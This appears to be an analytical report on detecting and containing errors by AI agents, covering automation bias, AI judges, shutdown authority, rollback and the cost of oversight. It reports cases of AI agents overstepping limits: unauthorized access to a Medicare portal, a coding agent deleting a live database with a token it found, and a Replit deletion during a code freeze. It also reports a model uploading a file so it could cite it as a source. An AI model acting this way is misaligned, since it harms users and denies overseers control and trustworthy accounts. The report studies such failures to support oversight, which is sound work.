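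*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives some idea of how often medical experts give up a correct judgment for an AI's wrong one. The experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, with and without advice from an AI. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched from their original judgment to the AI's 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of the assessments with AI, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

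The 7% understates how often experts accepted wrong advice, because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Wrong advice could have changed a correct judgment in far fewer of them. The experts had also formed their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, unlike most office reviewers, who see the answer first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labeling data. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favorable view of AI. If rejecting a refund means filling in a form while approving it takes one click, a company should expect its reviewers to approve too many refunds.

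The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts doing their real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used people recruited online, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Three tested experts on work that matched their jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. These results are more encouraging for a company whose specialists check work they care about than for one that hires people to click through hundreds of unfamiliar cases a day.

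Some countermeasures seem to work. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A refund reviewer could, for example, read the customer's file and choose an amount before seeing the agent's decision. This takes longer per case, so the same staff would have to check a smaller sample. The paper also cites mixed results for explanations, which helped when they made the answer easy to check but increased over-reliance in other studies.

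### When one AI checks another

Using a second AI as the reviewer seems to solve both problems, because it can check every case and doesn't get bored. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a survey of British business leaders by GWI, which sells consumer research. It reports that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Only 29% verify AI output most of the time, 31% check occasionally, and 36% cross-check it with a different AI tool. The last three shares add up to 96%, so respondents may have had to choose one answer. If so, many of the 36% use a second AI instead of checking the output themselves.

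Reported consequences included customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). ITPro gives no sample size, and GWI benefits if leaders conclude they need better data about real people.

Other surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. In AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), 79% of AI users say they verify output always or often, but AlphaSense sells AI research tools and surveyed heavy AI users. In *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026), 27% of 75 senior British marketing leaders say they always review AI output before using it, and 12% say they rarely or almost never do. All these answers are about how often people check, not how many errors they find.

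A second model is most useful for checking the first when the two make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of cases wrong and a checking model misses one error in ten. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, only 0.5% of cases go wrong unnoticed. But if a third of the agent's errors come from an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy that both models misread the same way, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 2% of cases go wrong unnoticed.

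A model that checks another model's work may make the same errors, because both learned from much of the same text or because one developer trained both with similar methods. If both read the same outdated policy or customer record, even a perfect checker will approve the wrong answer. Buying the second model from another supplier helps with errors that come from training, but not with errors in the company's own documents.

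The first model's answer can also influence the second model's. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence themselves and found that a false claim from an earlier screening could still change their verdict. This resembles automation bias in people. Telling the judges to disregard earlier claims doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can also remove the benefit of helpful corrections.

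An AI judge can still be useful. In the study with 60 outputs, a judge from the same model family as the system under test agreed with one human reviewer somewhat better than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.44 versus 0.36, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement). The judge scored only 0.15 with the other reviewer, and the application's automated release check agreed with that reviewer no better than chance. On this small sample, an AI judge was about as good as a second person, but neither was good enough to rely on alone.

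Ordinary software is often a better second check when it suits the task. A rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid can run on every case and doesn't depend on any model's interpretation of the policy. But it won't catch a refund of the right amount sent to the wrong customer.

### How long it took in documented cases

Several recent cases have public dates for both the start of an error and its discovery. In the best documented one, an agent that OpenAI was using to research medical spending gained unauthorized access on June 18, 2026 to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. It told Information Age that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

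Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delays day by day, using papers tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the incident, and another 29 to tell the Australian agency responsible. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They took another four days to confirm the problem. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19, nine days after the email.

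Anthropic's case shows how quickly a company can find old errors once it looks for them. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The review still missed an incident from January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* reports that Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant test records, but the search missed a set of them. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It disclosed the incident on September 9, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

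For Deloitte, the table shows the time from July 4, 2025, the date on its report, to August 22, when the first newspaper story appeared. Deloitte (2025) gives the report's date in its letter of apology to the department. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that a new version came out on October 3 and that further corrections followed in February 2026.

| Case | Error began | Company responsible knew | Time to notice | Disclosure or correction | Account |
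|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | By August 12 | Up to 8 weeks | Government told September 10 | Information Age |
| Three Anthropic test incidents | Earliest in April 2026 | July 24 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Organizations told from July 27; public July 30 | Anthropic |
| Fourth Anthropic test incident | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months | Public September 9 | CNA |
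| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | 9 days | Hugging Face went public July 16; OpenAI July 21 | OpenAI |
| Deloitte Australia's report | July 4, 2025 | August, from an outsider | Up to 7 weeks | Corrected October 3 | RealKM and DEWR |

An alarm helped in only one of these cases. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems, and a day later investigators connected it to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before the alarm.

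Smaller incidents can go unnoticed for months too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to the internet during a test in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that what appears to be the same incident was discovered on May 25, 2026, about seven months later.

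Reporting deadlines don't shorten these delays, and a company with poor monitoring can meet them all, because they start only once someone has noticed the incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other serious harms, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the days are counted from when the provider becomes aware. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives OpenAI's own targets as six or 12 business days for simpler cases, and these also apply only after someone has flagged an incident.

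The table can't show how long companies typically take to notice an error. Companies rarely publish errors they catch within minutes and can't publish those they never find, so the shortest and longest delays are missing. Four of the five cases also come from AI laboratories, which run unusually capable models, often with fewer safeguards than their commercial products. The cases show that even companies with strong technical staff and detailed records can take weeks or months to notice an error, so a company that expects to notice every serious error within an hour needs evidence from its own systems.

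## Stopping the system and undoing the damage

After someone responsible learns that an AI system is making errors, the company still has to stop the system and repair the damage. Stopping a chatbot that only answers questions may be as simple as taking a web page offline. An agent is harder to stop because it has access to other systems, may have actions queued, and does work that staff and software depend on.

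### The order of a shutdown

Somebody first has to decide to stop the agent. The person who sees the fault is often an analyst or a customer-service worker with no authority over a system the business relies on. A manager with that authority may be asleep or may want proof first. Stopping has an immediate, visible cost, while the damage from carrying on is still uncertain, so waiting for more evidence feels like the safe choice. With the hypothetical refund agent, each hour of waiting costs $1,200. A company can avoid much of this delay by naming someone on every shift who may stop the agent without asking permission, and by not punishing false alarms.

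Many companies don't seem to have settled who has the authority to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association, asked more than 3,400 specialists in IT audit, security, governance and privacy who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the security chief, while 20% didn't know. Chief information officers (CIOs) were also divided in the Dataiku survey of 685 CIOs, where 23% held shared teams responsible for a failed agent, 21% central IT, 20% the data or AI team, and 18% security, risk and compliance, according to Báo Mới's *81% doanh nghiệp mất kiểm soát các Agent AI*. Responsibility for harm is different from authority to stop a system, but a company that hasn't settled who is responsible probably hasn't settled who can stop the system either.

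The company then has to cut off the agent's access. Closing the program may not be enough, because other copies may be running or the agent may have passed part of its task to another agent. Agents act on other systems with credentials, such as passwords or tokens (strings of characters that software uses in place of a password). Canceling a credential stops every copy that uses it. This step is delayed if other software uses the same credential and would stop working too, or if the agent has found credentials that nobody meant to give it.

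Staff who stop an agent also need to deal with the actions it has already queued. Suppose the refund agent sends approved refunds to a payment system that pays them in one batch at midnight. If staff stop the agent at 6 p.m. and forget the batch, the company still pays all of that day's wrong refunds. Holding the batch prevents this but also delays about ten correct refunds for every wrong one.

Other systems may also need the agent's results. If the stock system counts returned goods from the agent's refund records, its numbers will be out of date once the agent stops, and it may order too much or too little. Staff can prepare for this only if they know which agents exist and which systems use their results. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* reports that 90% of surveyed CIOs were confident that they could see and track every agent in their organization. But 81% said they had no control over agents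 that employees built outside approved systems or never declared, so at least 71% said both. Báo Mới describes the 81% more mildly, as lacking full oversight. A CIO may well be able to see an agent without controlling it, but would then have to find the employee who built it before anyone could stop it.

Finally, someone or something has to take over the agent's work. In Dataiku's *95% of Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025), a Harris Poll survey of 812 senior data executives, 74% said they would go back to human-run processes if AI got more than 6% of its work wrong. That works only if enough people can still do the job. If a person needs six minutes to handle a refund case, 600 cases an hour take 60 people working at all times. A company that has kept only enough staff to have 20 working at all times can handle 200 an hour, so a 48-hour stop leaves a backlog of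 19,200 cases.

The remaining staff may also no longer know how to do the work. The people who used to decide refunds may have left or changed jobs, and newer employees may have only ever approved the agent's suggestions. The written instructions may describe screens that no longer exist. A manager who expects chaos after a shutdown will hesitate to order one.

A partial stop is sometimes better. The company can remove the agent's permission to pay refunds but let it keep recommending them. At two minutes per check, the 20 remaining people could review all 600 cases an hour. They might still approve wrong recommendations, but they would know there was a fault to look for.

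Another fallback is to switch to a different AI model. After the US government suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 75% of the CIOs told Dataiku that they planned to use more models to keep their business running. A second model helps if the first becomes unavailable, but not if the fault is in the company's refund policy or customer records, because the new model will use the same policy and records. Pan and colleagues found that the switch can also break the agent.

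### How quickly companies think they could stop an AI system

In the ISACA poll, 56% said they didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% said their organization has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly (ISACA, *The AI security gap*). Another 39% didn't know whether a documented process exists (ISACA, 2026). Among the 681 European respondents, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt a system and 21% said they could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026). ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

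People who answer "I don't know" are not overconfident. If nobody has ever timed a shutdown, that is the most accurate answer they can give. The 56% probably overstates how many companies don't know, because many respondents were auditors or privacy specialists whose colleagues in operations may have the answer. Overconfidence is still possible if whoever approved the deployment assumed the company could stop the system quickly, but the poll doesn't show what those people believed.

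The 32% who expect to halt a system within an hour are more likely to be overconfident. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 20% of the whole sample gave that answer even though their organization has no documented, regularly tested process. Some of them may be right, because simple tools are easy to switch off, but they have little evidence for their estimate.

The CIOs in the Dataiku survey were much less confident. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* reports that only 10% worldwide could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent across all their systems within one to two hours. That fits the 68% of British respondents who expected it to take more than 24 hours. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 5% could contain an agent within two hours and 27% later the same day, while 45% needed 24 to 48 hours and 23% needed longer. Dataiku sells software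 for managing AI agents, so it benefits from such results.

The two surveys differ partly because halting one AI system is easier than finding an agent and containing it everywhere it runs. The answer options may matter too. The four UAE shares add up to 100%, so it seems that CIOs either couldn't answer "don't know" or never did. Some CIOs who would have chosen that answer in ISACA's poll probably guessed in the UAE survey.

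Companies that are slow to contain an agent can still avoid harm. In the UAE, 62% of CIOs said they had caught a misbehaving agent before it affected the business or its customers, and 18% said an agent did affect them. Worldwide, the figures were 48% and 31%. Among CIOs who reported an incident, 78% in the UAE avoided harm, compared with 61% worldwide, even though UAE companies were slower than average to contain an agent. Taking two days to switch off an agent everywhere matters less if a check catches its action before it takes effect. UAE executives may also have overstated their success, since 93% said their chief executive had tied their job security to AI results.

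According to Decideo, 47% of the CIOs had deactivated more than 20 AI agents this year. But retiring an agent on a planned date, with a replacement ready, is much easier than stopping one on a Friday evening with refunds still waiting to be processed.

### What rollback can and can't restore

After stopping an agent, a company can try to roll back its changes. This works well for program code and documents, since ordinary software keeps every earlier version, but less well for a live business. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of more than 800 decision-makers whose organizations run agents in live systems. Only 30% had robust, fully tested rollback, and 43% said their recovery processes don't cover all agents or types of incident. Nearly all (95%) had targets for how quickly to recover, but almost half of those targets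 were informal or loosely defined, so it's hard to tell whether a company has missed one. Rubrik, which sells recovery software, supported the research.

A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it too. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that deleted a database and its snapshots (saved copies of its earlier state). An ordinary disk failure is unlikely to destroy both, but an agent whose credential lets it delete both can do so in a single task. Madden, whose company makes database tools, blames such failures on the tools rather than the agents.

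Rollback also removes correct work done since the error began. If the refund agent ran with its fault for three weeks, it decided 302,700 cases, of which 15,135 were wrong. Restoring the database to its state before the fault would erase the 287,565 correct decisions as well. It wouldn't bring back any money, and it would delete the company's record of whom it had paid.

The company would instead have to find and correct the wrong decisions one by one. At two minutes each, checking all 302,700 would take about 10,000 hours, or more than a year's work for five people. Good records can shorten this a lot. For example, if they show that the fault affected only customers who paid by gift card, staff can check only those customers' decisions. But only 49% of the British CIOs in the Dataiku survey could produce an audit trail explaining what an agent did, according to TechRadar.

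A rollback can't recover a refund or a confidential file that has already left the company. The company can ask for the money back, apologize or pay compensation, but the result depends on what other people agree to do.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

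To delete the data, the agent used a token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave full access to the company's account, including the power to delete live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced those rules.

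Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. The backups that PocketOS could see had disappeared with the volume, so it restored one that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database also no longer matched the records at Stripe, the payment processor, which was still charging some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the database.

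PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. PocketOS and Railway both confirmed the recovery, and Railway's chief executive said his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps its own disaster backups in a separate location, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. He says the customer is running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

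The permanent loss therefore seems to have been small, but the disruption lasted about two days. The restoration took very little of that time. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, but once he reached the right person, the problem was solved within half an hour. Crane told ABC News that he had thought his company was protected. Recovery was possible, but neither he nor the staff he first dealt with seem to have known how it could be done. A company that depends on a supplier's backups should find out beforehand what the supplier keeps and who can restore it.

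Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway already had a protection that would have prevented the emergency. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours and could be canceled until then. The route the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

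Another company had this problem before PocketOS. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes (Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Nobody was watching when the agent acted at PocketOS. Senior staff at the American brokerage Knight Capital were watching when its trading software failed on August 1, 2012, but the firm still lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The software was not AI, but it acted on its own at high speed. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

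Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was designed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the share counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg turned on and sent new orders continuously.

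Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

Soon after the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers tried to find the cause while the router was still sending orders.

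In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Abdelwahab writes that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may do more damage. Knight's engineers also kept going, probably because nobody had told them to disconnect first and look for the cause later.

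By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades. Stopping it didn't end the losses, because Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight would have lost heavily even if its staff had reacted faster. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute while the router ran. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, which would be quick for a confusing failure, the loss at that rate would still have been about $51 million.

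Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router after roughly one second. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000, or about $14 million with an automatic limit of $200 million.

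A person who stops the system can contain errors that add up over hours, such as the refund agent's. When harm is complete before anyone understands what is happening, a manual stop is too late, so a company has to limit that harm before starting the system.

The order also records what the company believed beforehand. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that he believed confirmed its trading controls met the regulator's rule. The eight senior employees who reported to him on the matter believed the controls complied, but the SEC found that they didn't. Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, but they hadn't asked what would happen if the router itself went wrong. A smaller failure in October 2011, when one trading desk used test data by mistake, had already cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without reviewing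 its controls as a whole.

### Limits set in advance

The table shows how far five kinds of limit could have helped in the two cases.

| Limit | PocketOS database | Knight Capital | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A token for domains only could not have deleted the data | Little help, because sending orders was the router's job | Wrong actions that are part of the job |
| Spending and rate caps | No help against a single command | A cap on total positions would have stopped the router almost at once | Slow faults, and single actions that do great harm |
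| Automatic cut-offs | Little help, because one command did all the damage | Comparing orders sent with orders received would have exposed the fault | Faults in anything the company doesn't measure |
| Delayed execution | PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel | Impractical, because trades can't wait | Errors that nobody notices during the delay |
| Separate backups | They brought the data back | No help, because the trades involved other parties | Payments, disclosures and work done since the last copy |

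**Narrow permissions** give an agent access only to what its task requires. But the company has to think of every credential the agent can find, not just those it was meant to use. PocketOS hadn't given its agent the token it used to delete the database. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping credentials out of files that agents read and by using credentials that expire soon after being issued.

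**Spending and rate caps** limit how much an agent can do in a given time. They have to be set above normal activity, which leaves room for errors. Suppose the refund agent normally pays out $12,000 an hour and the company caps it at $15,000. If a fault made the agent pay out 100 times the normal amount, the cap would stop it after 45 seconds. But the 5% fault raises payments only to $13,200 an hour, so the cap would never stop it. Over three weeks, a fault that stayed just below the cap could cost about $1.5 million.

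A second cap over a longer period can catch some slower faults. If the company also capped each week's refunds at 5% above normal, the same fault would reach the limit after about six and a half days, and the company would lose about $192,000 instead of $605,400. This works only if refunds are steady. A retailer whose refunds double after Christmas would have to raise the cap for that period, when a fault would also be easier to miss.

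**Automatic cut-offs** stop a system when some measure of its behavior becomes abnormal. They can be more sensitive than a cap because they can compare two quantities that should match, such as the orders a router receives and the orders it sends. A router that has received 212 orders should not send millions, however busy the market is. Knight had cut-offs that shut down some of its trading strategies when their profits or losses passed a limit, but it had none for the router. But a cut-off may interrupt an agent halfway through a task, for example after it has canceled a customer's old booking but before it has made the new one, so the company has to decide beforehand what should happen to unfinished work.

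**Delayed execution** gives people time to cancel an action. It suits actions that are rare, harmful if wrong and seldom urgent, such as deleting a database. Refunds can often wait a day too, because customers are used to waiting for them. But the delay has to be longer than it takes to notice the error. Several of the AI incidents with public dates went unnoticed for weeks or months, so a 48-hour delay would have ended long before anyone noticed.

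Requiring a person's approval works similarly. Crane proposes that destructive commands should require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. That takes little effort for an action that happens twice a year, but not for 600 refunds an hour. In ISACA's poll, 36% of respondents said that people approve most AI actions before the actions take effect. The protection depends on how carefully those people read what they approve.

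**Separate backups** protect data only if they are recent and the agent has no credential that reaches them. A company that copies its database once a day loses 12 hours of work on average when it restores a copy, while PocketOS would have lost three months. Even after restoring a perfect copy, the company has to reconcile it with the records of banks, suppliers and other systems, which have changed since the copy was made.

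A limit also has to cover every route by which the system can act. Knight had checks earlier in its order system, but its safeguards at the last point before the market were inadequate. Railway had a 48-hour delay in its dashboard but not on the route that software used. Either company could truthfully have told a reviewer that it had such protections. A more useful review starts from the worst action the system could take, such as deleting the customer database, and traces every credential and connection that would allow it.

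## What oversight costs and whether the gains survive it

Reviews, cut-offs and spare staff all cost money, so a company can contain errors well but spend everything the AI saved on doing so. A serious objection to the claim that companies can have both the gains and the containment is that much of the saving comes from removing the people whose work revealed errors.

Someone who handles refunds by hand reads the customer's file, the order and the policy before deciding, and may notice a duplicate claim or a policy that no longer matches the website. The company doesn't pay extra for this checking. When an AI agent makes the decision instead, the company has to pay people to do the checking as a separate task, and they see the agent's answer before they review the case.

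The objection is right that checking now costs money. Whether a company still saves money depends on how much less it costs to check a case than to handle it.

### The refund agent's budget

In the earlier examples, handling a refund took six minutes and checking one took two. If paid breaks, training and meetings raise those figures to ten and three minutes, handling 600 cases by hand takes 100 staff hours and costs $2,500 at $25 an hour. The agent handles them in an hour for $100, saving $2,400 if nobody reviews its work. Checking every case takes 30 staff hours and costs $750, which reduces the saving to $1,650. Checking a random 5% costs $37.50 and leaves a saving of about $2,360.

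The refund agent keeps 69% of the saving even with full review, so the objection is overstated in its case. The objection is much more convincing for work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, such as a contract summary that a lawyer can verify only by reading the contract. The refund agent would save nothing if each check took 9.6 minutes.

The table below includes the cost of errors, which these figures leave out. In the second and third rows, the familiar fault, which affects 5% of cases, appears every three months, costs $1,200 an hour and runs for three weeks unless a reviewer recognizes it. In the last row, the agent sends a file of customer records to the wrong person once in a million cases, or about every ten weeks, at a cost of $2 million. Under full review, staff check each case before the agent acts, but when they review only a sample, they check it afterwards.

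| Average saving per hour (invented) | No review | 5% sample | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | $2,400 | $2,360 | $1,650 |
| Fault that reviewers always recognize | $2,120 | $2,360 | $1,650 |
| Fault that reviewers never recognize | $2,120 | $2,090 | $1,370 |
| Rare $2 million error that reviewers always recognize | $1,200 | $1,160 | $1,650 |

Cheap sampling preserves nearly all of the gain when faults are frequent and visible. When a fault looks like normal work, extra review only adds cost, and full review leaves the company worst off. The agent still makes money during such a fault, because it saves $2,400 an hour and loses $1,200. A company could therefore have a net gain for years while containing errors poorly, and mistake the gain for proof that its controls work.

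Sampling also fails to stop rare, expensive errors. The sample would include such an error only one time in twenty, and by then the agent would already have sent the file. Full review does better than sampling only if reviewers recognize at least six in ten of these errors. People who see one bad case in a million are unlikely to manage that, so it would be cheaper and safer to stop the agent from sending files at all.

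A simple rule shows which cases deserve a check before the agent acts:

**chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the check**

Each check here costs $1.25. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a wrong refund costs $40, and reviewers catch one error in three, then a check saves an average of about 27 cents, so checking every refund costs more than it saves. For a $2,000 refund, the same check saves an average of about $13. If one refund in a hundred is that large, the company can check all the large ones for $7.50 an hour and sample the rest.

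### What an extra safe case costs

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimated the trade-off between reliability and oversight from real records. They used a multinational company's public log of 251,734 purchasing cases, which covers about 1.6 million steps between ordering goods and paying for them. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each point in a case by the latest activity, the type of item, the rule for verifying the invoice, the value, and whether a person or software acted. This gives 668 different situations.
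2. Count how often each possible next step followed each situation.
3. Calculate the entropy of those next steps, which measures how hard they are to predict. If p is the share of times that a given step came next, **entropy = −Σ p log₂ p**. It is zero if the same step always follows, one bit for an even choice between two steps and two bits for an even choice between four.
4. Pass the decision to a person if the situation has come up fewer than 50 times, if its entropy is above a chosen limit or if a lot of money is at stake. Otherwise, let the agent take the most common next step.

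The researchers built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. They counted a case as safe if, at every step, the agent either asked a person or took the action the log recorded next.

| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Going from the loosest limit to the strictest adds 1.12 human decisions per case and makes 10.4 more cases per hundred safe. Each additional safe case therefore takes about 11 human decisions. At the refund agent's $1.25 per check, that would be about $13, so the stricter limit would save money if an unsafe case cost more than that. Purchasing decisions probably take longer than three minutes, which would raise the cost.

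The log also shows why automating most steps may save less labor than it seems. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the agent could take 53.3% of all steps alone, but only 7.1% of cases would never need a person. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent makes over half the decisions, even if staff still had to open about 93 of every 100 cases. With a limit of 2.0 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, and 49.6% of cases would never need a person.

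The percentages of safe cases don't predict how current AI would perform. The simulated agent copies the most common past step and can't read an invoice, so a modern model could do much better. The test also counts sensible alternatives as mistakes. But it assumes that people always decide correctly, which makes human oversight look more effective than it is.

### When staff stop checking

A company that budgets for review assumes its workers will do the checks. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model whether a rational worker would do them. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. In their main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6, so a success rate of p is worth 14p − 6, minus the worker's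 effort.

Take a worker who is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the time, and for whom doing the task costs 1 unit of effort:

- By hand: 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 1 = **3.5**
- AI without checking, if the worker knows that it succeeds 65% of the time: 14 × 0.65 − 6 = **3.1**
- AI without checking, if the worker believes that it succeeds 70% of the time: 14 × 0.70 − 6 = **3.8**

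This worker does every task by hand when they rate the AI correctly. If they overrate it by five points, they hand over every task and their payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.1. The employer's payoff falls more, from 7.2 to 4.9, or by about a third, because the employer values a success at 14, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

This small mistake has a large effect because a worker in the model does best by delegating either everything or nothing. The mistake also weakens checking by workers who are better at it, because they expect to find 30 errors in 100 tasks instead of 35. Huang and colleagues find that this overestimate widens the range of workers who become less valuable to their employer. If workers instead believe the AI succeeds only 60% of the time, more of them work by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

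Workers may hand a task to an AI even when they correctly believe it is worse at the task. In the model, a worker for whom the task takes 2 units of effort gets 2.5 from doing it by hand and 3.1 from using the AI without checking, so the worker hands it over. The employer's value then falls from 6.9 to 4.9. Paying workers for checking helps if the employer can observe it. Buying a somewhat better AI can backfire, because people who are poor at checking may then stop working by hand.

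All these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI got 80% of tasks right, unchecked delegation would benefit the employer too. Huang and colleagues show how to fill in the model with data from a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time but matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 39.5% of cases, down from 44.7% without it. The difference is only two cases, so it doesn't test the model.

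### How a better AI can lead to fewer successes

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study what happens when AI improves but workers overrate it. A worker has a fixed number of hours. Each project needs some set-up time, after which the AI attempts it and the worker spends time t checking and correcting the result. If a stands for the AI's capability, the AI succeeds alone with probability 1 − e^(−a), and the worker corrects a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t). Longer checks make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects:

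**successful projects = (1 − e^(−a − t)) × total hours ÷ (set-up time + t)**

The worker chooses t to maximize this. If he overestimates a, he checks too little. The table applies the formula to a worker with 100 hours and one hour of set-up per project. In the last column, he believes a is twice its true value.

| AI's true success rate alone | Rate the overconfident worker believes | Successful projects, accurate belief | Successful projects, overconfident worker |
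|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 16% | 29% | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| 29% | 50% | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| 50% | 75% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

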